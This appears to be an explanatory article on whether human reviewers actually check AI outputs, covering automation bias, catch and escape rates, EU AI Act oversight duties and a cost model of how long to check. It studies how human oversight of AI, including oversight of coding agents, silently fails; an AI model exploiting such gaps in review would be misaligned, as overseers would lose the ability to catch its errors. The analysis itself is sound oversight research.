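# Measuring whether people actually review AI outputs

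## What counts as reviewing an AI's output

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone uses it. Programmers approve code written by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps without a person directing each one. Radiologists look over scans that software has already marked, and benefits officers confirm or change the scores that a program gives to claimants. Organisations rely on these reviewers to stop the AI's mistakes, and usually keep a record that somebody approved each output. That record is weak evidence of a review, because reviewing takes several steps and a reviewer can skip any of them, or do them badly, and still approve the output with a click.

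### One change to a billing program

An imaginary company sells a subscription for €93 a month. A developer there asks a coding agent to add refunds for customers who cancel partway through a month. Within minutes, the agent changes four files, writes and runs some tests, summarises its work and asks the developer to approve the change. The code wrongly treats every month as 30 days long. A customer who leaves after 10 March has 21 of 31 days left and should get €63 back, but the program refunds €62. The agent's tests all pass because they only use dates in April and June, which have 30 days.

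The developer's review can stop this error only if five things happen. The change has to reach her, and she has to look at it. She has to make a diagnostic check, meaning one whose result depends on whether the error is present. She then has to recognise what the result means, and reject or repair the change before the company starts using it.

If she has set the tool to accept edits of this sort automatically, the change goes through under her name without reaching her. Coverage is the share of outputs that reach a human reviewer, and it can be low even when the log of approvals is complete. She may also be shown only a plan or a summary, and never see the code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. In this case the plan would have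 been faultless, since "refund the unused days" is exactly what the company wants.

Even when code reaches a developer for review, she may approve it without examining it, which is called rubber-stamping. Agents ask for permission repeatedly during a task, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the "approval fatigue" that follows, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Rubber-stamping can be hard to spot from outside, because a developer who scrolls through four files while thinking about something else has still opened all of them.

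A more conscientious developer reruns the agent's tests, and they pass. They would pass with or without the error, so she has learned nothing about whether the code handles month lengths correctly, though she has spent time and left signs of effort. The developers in the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite similarly assumed that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks on single functions). Trying a date in March would have been diagnostic, as would reading the line that divides by 30 and asking what happens in a 31-day month. But a check is diagnostic only for a particular error, so trying a March date would not show whether the program pays the same refund twice.

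If she does try 10 March, the screen shows a refund of €62.00, which looks reasonable. She won't see that it is a euro short unless she works out the right figure herself. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem among operators of automated industrial plants. A classic way to hold an operator's attention was to make him keep a log by hand, but Bainbridge noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

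Even an error that the developer has recognised can get through. The release may have gone out an hour before she noticed. She may mention the problem in a comment but approve anyway because the deadline is today, or change the 30 to 31 and so break April. In each case the log entry is the same, "approved by a human". Because each step depends on the earlier ones, small failure rates compound. If each of the five steps succeeded 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, the review would stop the error only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

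### Counting what the reviewer catches

A process measure records what a reviewer did before deciding, such as whether the developer opened the file with the refund formula, how long she kept it open, and which dates she tried. An outcome measure records the results, such as how many errors she caught and how many she missed. A 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, discussed both kinds. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) lists whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs and whether they follow the agreed protocol.

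The process of a review and its outcome don't always match. A developer can put plenty of effort into rerunning an agent's tests and still miss the error in its change. Another might reject the change because she dislikes the variable names, which stops the error even though she never found it. Measures of process and measures of outcome therefore both raise a question of validity, the degree to which a measure shows what people take it to show.

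Outcome measures begin with a count. Take 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer who accepts or rejects each one:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI output wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The AI error rate, *q*, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The wrongful override rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes for the worse, here 4 of 80, or 5%. It is easy to calculate the catch rate with the wrong denominator, such as all 100 outputs, which gives 12%, or the 16 rejections, which gives 75%.

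The escape rate is the share of released outputs that still contain an error after review, and it depends on what the organisation does with the 16 rejected outputs. If it discards them, it releases 84 outputs, 8 of them wrong, for an escape rate of about 9.5%. If somebody corrects the 12 wrong ones and leaves the 4 right ones unchanged, it releases all 100 and the escape rate is 8%. The formula for this second case is *q* × (1 − *c*), or 0.20 × 0.40, and it holds only if every detected error is properly corrected. If the reviewer had also rewritten the 4 right outputs and introduced errors into them, 12 of the 100 released outputs would be wrong.

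A catch rate means little without the wrongful override rate beside it, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. (Signal detection theory combines the two into a sensitivity index, a measure of how well someone tells wrong from right.)

Filling in the table is the hard part. An organisation that has only its approval records knows the bottom row, 84 accepted and 16 rejected, but not how many outputs in each group were wrong. To find out, someone has to check the outputs without relying on the reviewer's verdict. Arithmetic is enough to check a refund, but a ranking of job applicants may have no agreed correct answer, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*).

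### Automation bias and complacency

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, describe two habits that let errors through. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Complacency is the tendency to watch a trusted system less closely than the task requires, and so miss its failures. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that both affect experts as well as beginners, that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not remove it.

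Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other available evidence contradicts it. The developer makes this error if she approves the 30-day formula while the company's specification, open beside it, calls for actual days. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. The developer makes this error if an automatic scanner misses a security hole and she doesn't look for one because it raised no alarm. Omissions are easy to leave out of a count because there is no recommendation on the screen to accept or reject, so whoever fills in the table has to treat the absence of an alarm as an output that somebody could have overruled.

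A missed error alone does not show that a reviewer has either habit. The developer who tried 10 March and misread the result had looked for other evidence, but she did not know what the right number was.

Bainbridge gave reasons to expect even good workers to monitor automation poorly. Vigilance experiments had found that a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also monitor badly once the automatic system has run acceptably for a long time. A deeper problem is that the company installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it works properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since a person checking a computer that uses more factors and works faster can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

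How well that argument applies to AI output depends on whether checking the output is easier than producing it. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, where the operator had to keep up in real time. The developer can take as long as her employer allows, and she can find the refund error with one sum on paper, which is far less work than writing the program. Her position is much closer to that of Bainbridge's operator when she supervises an agent while it runs, because agents generate intermediate steps faster than a user can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell and colleagues describe.

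### A legal duty without a catch rate

The European Union's AI Act makes this kind of checking compulsory for high-risk systems, a class that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and education. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a catch rate or any other figure for how well overseers must perform.

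As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set them to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. One stated reason for the changes is that the technical standards are late, and a workable test of "effective" would most likely come from those standards. Langer and colleagues expect such tests to fall somewhere between two extremes, a checklist and an experiment. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had training. It is cheap, but an overseer who catches nothing can pass it. In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while testers see whether they detect its errors. This is expensive, and the results may not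 carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

Rules like these rest on beliefs about what overseers can do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses a dozen such beliefs in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and says they often turn out to be false. One is that an overseer can override the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined their level of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The review therefore failed when it came to changing the category, even if the adviser had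 noticed a mistake.

People also assume that the overseer will be paying attention. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was watching a television show on her phone. Another assumption is that overseers want to find errors, though their employer may give them reasons not to. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019, staff were supposed to validate the debt notices that the system produced. Many passed them on without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. The EDPS takes these cases from other investigations and doesn't report how many wrong outputs people caught or let through, so the cases are good evidence of how review fails but can't be used to estimate how often.

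The requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias also rests on the assumption that awareness helps. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. The EDPS is more hopeful about one kind of training, citing research in which people who experienced the system's failures firsthand during training became less prone to the bias. Training of that kind may well help, even though a warning on a slide does not.

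The EDPS considers oversight effective when it tangibly improves outcomes. Taken literally, this means that someone who carefully checks an AI's output during a month when it makes no mistakes is not overseeing it effectively, because there was nothing to improve. The EDPS also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer needs a means to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions make a review possible, but meeting them doesn't show that one took place. The developer at the subscription company could have met all four when she reran the agent's tests, saw them pass and approved the refund code.

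## Why the joint score does not show whether anyone checked

The joint score is the quality of what a person and an AI produce together, such as the share of final decisions that are right. It is often the easiest thing to measure, because it requires only the finished decisions and a way to mark them. The subscription company, for example, could recompute a sample of its refunds. But a good score doesn't show that the reviewers are doing their job. A reviewer who catches most of the AI's errors can end up with the same score as one who catches none, as a little algebra shows.

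### One score, many possible reviewers

A final result can be wrong for two reasons. Either the AI was wrong and the reviewer missed it, or the AI was right and the reviewer spoiled it. With *q* as the AI error rate, *c* as the catch rate and *f* as the wrongful override rate, missed errors make up *q*(1 − *c*) of all cases and spoiled outputs make up (1 − *q*)*f*. Adding the two together gives the joint error rate:

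joint error rate = *q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*f*

This assumes that the reviewer corrects every error she catches, and that every wrongful override ends in a wrong result.

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything lets all 500 errors through, so the joint error rate is 5%. Another reviewer catches 300 of the errors (60%) but wrongly overrides 285 of the right outputs (3%). With the 200 errors she misses, that makes 485 wrong results, or 4.85%. Her score is close to the first reviewer's because the errors she adds nearly cancel out the ones she catches.

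Knowing the AI error rate does not settle what the reviewer did, because very different reviewers arrive at the same 4.85%:

| Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | AI errors left in | Errors added | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 485 | 0 | 4.85% |
| 60% | 3% | 200 | 285 | 4.85% |
| 98% | 5% | 10 | 475 | 4.85% |

Together, the joint error rate and the AI's own error rate, *q*, do set a minimum on the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer caught. Wrongful overrides can only add errors, so if the joint error rate is below *q*, that share must be at least 1 − (joint error rate ÷ *q*). In the table the minimum is 3%. If the joint error rate had been 2%, the minimum would have been 60%, which is decent evidence that someone was catching errors. But this calculation requires the AI's error rate to have been measured on the same cases, before review.

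If a company tracks only the joint error rate, a change in the AI can hide a change in the reviewers. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and reviewers catch 60% of its errors and never override a correct output. The joint error rate is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. A year later, a better model is wrong only 2% of the time, but the reviewers have stopped catching errors. The joint error rate is 0.02 × 1, which is still 2%, even though the reviewers used to catch 300 errors in every 10,000 outputs and now catch none.

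The joint score is also a slow instrument when errors are rare. If an AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases and nobody checks it, the joint score is 99.5%. A reviewer who catches four errors in five, with no wrongful overrides, raises it to 99.9%. To tell those two scores apart, a common standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two joint error rates, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

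*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With error rates of 0.005 and 0.001, the formula gives about 2,900 cases per group, so somebody has to mark about 5,800 finished cases to find roughly 15 wrong results in one group and 3 in the other. In nearly all the other cases the AI was right, and those cases don't show whether the reviewer would have noticed an error. For the reviewers at 5.0% and 4.85%, the same formula gives more than 300,000 cases each.

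### Experiments that also looked at the reviewers

A few recent experiments report both a joint score and some information about how people reached it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which nine teams of experienced players worked with AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers of two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly picked AI and 81.7% for the final answers. Always copying the better of the two AI answers would have scored only 77.6%, so the players must have contributed something.

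Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers. This isn't good evidence that the players accepted AI answers without checking them, because they had to choose whenever the two AIs disagreed, and they may have already worked out a matching answer themselves.

The teams' reasons for revising their answers are less reassuring than their score. One of the researchers noted these reasons from video recordings. In 54.8% of the revisions the team followed the agreement of the two AIs, in 35.0% it relied on its own knowledge, and in 4.4% it followed an AI's explanation. Following agreement is a sensible rule, and it was always right in the coded decisions, but it does not involve checking the answer and does not protect the team when both AIs make the same mistake. Gor and colleagues compared first and final answers and found that teams were more likely to abandon a correct answer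 when the AIs agreed on a wrong one.

In a study of court work, the joint score made the reviewers look worse than they were. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can order payment by default, but it must first check that the filing meets certain legal requirements, such as that the debt is not too old. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained 66 law students to make these checks on real cases from Los Angeles. Some students worked alone, and others saw an AI's verdict on each requirement with supporting quotations from the filing. The assisted students were one to three percentage points more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, and two points less accurate on the seventh.

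Worledge and colleagues looked at the cases in which the AI was wrong and found that the students had caught most of its mistakes. A court administrator who saw only the joint scores might conclude that the students had clicked through the AI's verdicts. The joint error can stay close to the AI's own even when students check, because it adds the correct verdicts they overrule to the mistakes they miss. On the requirement about the date of the last payment, the AI was wrong in 13% of cases and the assisted students in 12%. If, for illustration, the students caught 60% of the AI's mistakes on this point, the ones they missed would account for 5.2 of the 12 percentage points. The other 6.8 would have to come from correct verdicts that they overruled, about 8% of all the correct ones. In that case, telling the students to be more suspicious of the AI could easily make their results worse.

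The joint score also depends on who wrote the answer key. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings, both with and without an AI's suggestions. The researchers graded the marks using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall (the share of true events that a scorer finds) with precision (the share of the scorer's marks that are right).

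| | F1 by the labels used to train the AI | F1 by expert consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Scorers with AI | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

AI help improved the scorers' results a good deal when measured against the first key, but they still did much worse than the AI. The researchers built the second key mostly from the scorers' own unaided marks. The help made no difference against that key, and the scorers' lead over the AI was too small to be statistically significant with eight people. So the teams did not clearly beat the AI on single events by either key. The first key is also a weak test of review because the AI learned from its labels, so scorers move closer to it by adopting the AI's suggestions, whether or not they examine them.

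The scorers' edits are more informative than either column. After marking two recordings unaided, the scorers could revise their marks with the AI's suggestions on the screen. They added many events and deleted very few. Measured against the consensus key, recall rose from 69% to 84%, precision fell from 51% to 44%, and the F1 score did not change. Kraft and colleagues concluded that the scorers could not, on average, tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. One scorer mostly added whatever the AI proposed, and in a different round looked only at the parts of the night that the AI had highlighted. Measured against the AI's own key, this scorer's F1 score after revision was 0.56, exactly the group average.

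### What a disappointing score can mean

Concern about idle reviewers often draws on an experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the candidates who were good at mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how good each candidate was. He randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one, and told them roughly how accurate theirs was. He expected recruiters with the 85% AI to make less effort, which in his model is a reasonable response to good advice, and so to make worse decisions than those with the 75% AI.

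Recruiters without AI were right 72.3% of the time. The better AI added 2.1 percentage points to that and the worse one 3.1, a gap that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The paper's main result uses a second measure, a ten-point scale that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence. On that scale, recruiters with the worse AI scored higher, at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The difference in working time was much clearer. Recruiters with the worse AI spent 10 or 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, which is a lot when the average without AI was 20 seconds, but they did not open significantly more of the information. The joint scores of about 74% and 75% therefore don't show how differently the two groups worked.

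The experiment became a standard warning. In the book *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick wrote that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, although the recruiters with high-quality AI were slightly more accurate. HBS AI Institute, the Harvard centre where Dell’Acqua has been a postdoctoral fellow, was still presenting the experiment as foundational research in 2026. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quoted Mollick's passage but argued that the recruiters would have done better to follow the AI blindly, since it was right 85% of the time and they were right about 74% of the time. Collins also doubted that the accuracy result would replicate, and pointed out that the recruiters had read differently worded descriptions of their AIs (one performed "very well", the other "well"), so the wording could have caused the effect.

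Collins's comparison shows that a poor joint score does not necessarily mean rubber-stamping. A reviewer who approves everything scores exactly what the AI scores, so a team that does worse than its AI must have changed some right answers into wrong ones. In the formula, the joint error rate exceeds *q* only when (1 − *q*)*f* is larger than *qc*. The recruiters with the better AI scored 74%, so they must have overruled at least about 12% of its correct recommendations and were not approving everything.

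The same reasoning applies to large summaries of research on human-AI teams. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes, from 106 experiments according to MIT Sloan. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Combining them tended to help where the people alone were better than the AI alone.

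Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They found the same pattern in a mostly new set of 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (an effect size of -0.35). But only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, so for the rest there is no way to tell whether the person improved the AI's output or made it worse.

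The negative averages don't prove that people fail to check AI output properly, because they combine experiments in which the shortfall can have different causes. Where the AI was the stronger partner, people who simply adopted its answers would have matched it, so the shortfall must come from changes they made. Where the person was the stronger partner, following the AI too readily could produce the same shortfall.

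The experiments may also have given people little chance to do well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and participants never learned which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. Teams that received it scored slightly above the better partner (*g* = 0.12) and teams without it slightly below (*g* = −0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero. No experiment had assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Most of the 10 also reported only an average over all the cases, which gives people's first attempts as much weight as later ones that could reflect learning. A reviewer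 can check every output carefully and still score badly if she has had no way to find out where the AI tends to go wrong.

Another, more basic problem with pooling "team" results is that some papers don't specify who could see the AI's output. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human-AI teaming in full and found that only 20 specified this. They picked the papers for variety, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. But when a paper omits this information, readers can't know which team members could have reviewed anything.

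### If only the results matter

Someone who runs such a system might reply that this doesn't matter, because a customer who receives the right refund has no reason to care whether the AI worked it out or a reviewer fixed it. Collins takes this reasoning further and argues that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like the recruiters' altogether.

The joint score is enough for many decisions. A firm choosing between an AI alone, a person alone and the two together should compare their scores, as long as it has a trustworthy answer key and enough cases, its errors are about equally serious, and next year's cases will resemble this year's. Sorting support requests might qualify, since sending one to the wrong department delays it by a few minutes. If adding reviewers doesn't change the error rate, the firm has good grounds to stop paying for review, even if the reviewers are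 conscientious and catch plenty of errors.

The joint score is not enough when a few errors matter far more than the others. In the court experiment, 11 of the 204 assisted reviews concerned a filing with a defect so serious that the court should have refused judgment. The assisted students rejected 9 of those 11 filings, but across all 204 reviews they were right about whether to refuse judgment only 90% of the time. Someone who approved every filing would have scored higher, at 95%, while missing all 11.

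The court's own record shows the same pattern. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found that the court had granted every one, although six had defects of this serious kind. The court was therefore 93% accurate but caught none of the six. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case, so they may well have looked at each file and still missed the defects. A score that weights all errors equally can't reflect how much such misses matter.

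A joint score also describes only the cases that went into it. The refund program that treats every month as 30 days long would make no errors in April, with or without a reviewer, and would start underpaying customers in May. Or suppose two companies both have a joint error rate of 2%. The first company's AI is wrong 5% of the time, and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors. The second company's AI is wrong 2% of the time, and its reviewers catch none. If harder cases raise both AIs' error rates to 10% and the catch rates stay the same, the joint error rate rises to 4% at the first company and 10% at the second. Such shifts in difficulty are common. In the sleep study, the AI's F1 score ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 depending on the recordings.

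Some claims are about the reviewers themselves. An organisation that tells a regulator or a customer that its staff check every decision, and would stop a bad one, is making a claim about coverage and the catch rate. The company whose reviewers catch nothing could make that claim and cite its 2% error rate, but the claim would be false. The EU AI Act's oversight duty for high-risk systems likewise concerns what the overseers are able to do, and a more accurate model does not make them better at noticing a wrong output. Similarly, an AI company that relies on its staff to stop an agent from taking a harmful action will have a clean record until the agent attempts one, even if nobody is watching.

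## Deciding how much checking to expect

A reviewer who checks very little may be doing the job well. Checking takes time, and the more reliable an AI is, the more of that time goes to correct outputs. If a coding agent gets one change in a thousand wrong and the company can undo a bad change in five minutes, a developer who spends ten minutes checking each change spends 10,000 minutes on a thousand changes to save at most five. We can't tell whether a reviewer is careless without some idea of how much a careful one would check.

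### How often a good monitor would look

The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can show that a person monitoring an automated system was complacent without first specifying how often an optimal monitor would look. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone who divides their attention perfectly between several instruments will sometimes be looking at the wrong one. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes their view that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

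Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, worked out how often people should check an automated system in a flight simulator. Their 24 participants steered with a joystick, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges. The system corrected most abnormal gauge readings, and participants had ten seconds to catch each one it failed to correct. It corrected 87.5% of malfunctions for some participants, 56.25% for others, and alternated between the two rates for the rest. In a pilot study, people looked at one task at a time to the beat of a metronome, which showed how much worse they did as they looked less often. From these results, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated that the best strategy was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds at either level of reliability.

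An eye tracker showed that people whose automation was always reliable looked at the gauges too little by this standard, and less than the other participants did. They also missed the most failures. But their monitoring improved after the first few ten-minute blocks, and by the eighth of twelve it was about as good as everyone else's. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which is supposed to grow as people get used to a reliable system. These participants' detection rate stayed low throughout, so a researcher who counted only the failures they caught would have missed the improvement in monitoring.

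The 4.3-second figure depends on a judgement about how much a missed failure matters. Bagheri and Jamieson scored monitoring by the percentage of failures missed. A block with the reliable automation contained two failures and a block with the less reliable automation contained seven, so missing both counted as badly as missing all seven. If each missed failure had counted equally instead, people with the reliable automation would have had less reason to look.

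Some critics go further than Moray and Inagaki. *Complacency*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, reports the objection that no one can rigorously define the optimal rate for supervising a complex system, which would make complacency impossible to establish. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist whose work Aerossurance describes, proposed dropping the label and asking what risk the person perceived and how much risk they were willing to tolerate, which are easier questions to answer. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) keep the term in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* and define it as sub-optimal monitoring, which accepts Moray and Inagaki's condition. However, their scale measures a person's general tendency to be complacent, so a high score wouldn't show that the person had monitored any particular system too little.

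The objection that nobody can define the optimum is stronger for a cockpit than for a refund program. Code stays the same while a developer reads it, and her main decision is when to stop reading. A rough answer to that needs only four numbers. (Research on advice has a related benchmark, the best decisions a rational person could make with the same advice, but it concerns the decisions and not the time.)

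### When to stop checking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes the answer from the theory of search that B. O. Koopman wrote up for the US Navy in 1946. Suppose an output contains an error, and a reviewer looks through it steadily without knowing where the error is. If she needs κ minutes on average to find it, her chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

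With κ = 5, she has a 63% chance of finding the error within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. Each further five minutes gives her a 63% chance of finding the error if she has missed it so far, so each adds less to her overall chance than the five minutes before.

An error that she finds takes *R* minutes to repair. One that she misses costs *c*_d minutes downstream, for instance in complaints and corrections. The AI is wrong with probability *q*, so the expected cost of an output in minutes, including the checking, is

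*V* + *q* × [(1 − e^(−*V*/κ)) × *R* + e^(−*V*/κ) × *c*_d]

She should keep checking as long as another minute saves more than a minute later. After *V* minutes, the chance that an error exists and that she still hasn't found it is *q*e^(−*V*/κ). She finds such errors at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and each one saves *c*_d − *R* minutes. Further checking therefore saves *q*(*c*_d − *R*)e^(−*V*/κ)/κ minutes per minute spent. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

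*V** = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c*_d − *R*)

The threshold *q*† is the error rate at which even the first moments of checking are barely worthwhile. If the AI is wrong less often than that, the best policy is not to check at all.

Take an error that needs 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but 600 minutes, or ten hours, to sort out if it gets through. Then *q*† is 5/590, or about 0.85%, and the best checking time depends on the AI as follows:

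| AI error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The escape rate doesn't improve as the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, because the reviewer correctly responds by checking less. Lijo concludes that a better AI speeds up the work but doesn't reduce escaped errors until its error rate drops below *q*†. Making errors easier to find does reduce escapes. If a clearer display cut κ from 5 minutes to 1, the reviewer of the AI with a 10% error rate would need only about 4 minutes per output, and the escape rate would fall to 0.17%.

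Under these assumptions, a sensible reviewer of the 1% AI would catch only 15% of errors. The reviewers who stopped catching errors when a better model cut their AI's error rate from 5% to 2% might also have been sensible. If *q*† at their company was 2%, they were right to catch 60% of errors with the old model and none with the new one. But if the loss from a missed error were 60,000 minutes instead of 600, even the reviewer of the 1% AI should spend 24 minutes on each output and catch 99% of the errors.

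### Reviewers who misjudge the AI

The checking time that seems best to a reviewer depends on the error rate she expects, which may be wrong. Suppose she thinks the AI is wrong 1% of the time, but the true rate is 10%. She checks for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes and catches 15% of the errors, so about 8.5% of outputs go out with an error, ten times as many as necessary. She appears to save 12 minutes on each output, but the extra errors take up about 46 minutes later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

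Overestimating the error rate does much less harm than underestimating it. A reviewer who believes the rate is 10% when it is 1% loses about 7 minutes per output overall, because the extra errors she catches offset part of the extra time she spends checking. Someone who is unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards checking more.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers weigh costs in roughly this way. Lijo cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people weighed the cost of checking against what was at stake. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer on each application when they had the less accurate AI, which is the direction the formula predicts. These results don't show that anyone checked the right amount, which would require measuring the costs.

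Lijo set the time lost to each check and each missed error in an experiment, but the reviewers were AI systems. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. Some briefs had one planted wrong figure. Lijo told the model to count each lookup in the filings as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of 27 minutes saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. When told that the error rate was 2%, the model checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 10% and above, it always checked everything. It rarely did partial checks, though a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

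When Lijo told the model that the error rate was 3% and it was really 30%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs did when the model knew the true rate. The model corrected the error in every review where it looked at a line that exposed it, so wrong figures got through only when it opened no such line. The experiment is weak evidence about how people behave, because the model's costs were written into its instructions, but it does show that a wrong belief about the error rate is enough to make a competent reviewer miss errors.

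### Where the formula breaks down

The formula allows for only one error per output. A change to four files can easily contain several, and a developer who stops after finding one leaves the others in place. If she keeps reading and finds each error independently, the formula still works with the average number of errors per output in place of *q*, as long as each error does the same amount of harm. With an average of two errors, the best checking time is about 27 minutes.

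The search law also assumes that spending more time looking makes a reviewer more likely to find an error. But the developer could rerun the agent's tests all afternoon without finding the refund error. κ is infinite for that method, while it may be two minutes for working out a sum on paper. Relying on a reviewer's average speed on easy errors also makes hard ones look easier to find than they are. Lijo tried detection curves of other shapes. The logarithmic formula no longer held, but a reviewer who trusted the AI too much still checked less and missed more in 11 of 12 comparisons, with no difference in the other. The 12 minutes are therefore a rough guide, though the direction of the effect is fairly safe to rely on.

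Companies also rarely know the AI's error rate, and they need good evidence that it is below *q*† before they stop checking. If someone audits *k* outputs thoroughly and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*k*. Showing that it is below 0.85% therefore takes 352 audits with no errors, all on the same kind of work. After that, the company still needs occasional audits, or it won't notice when an update makes the AI worse.

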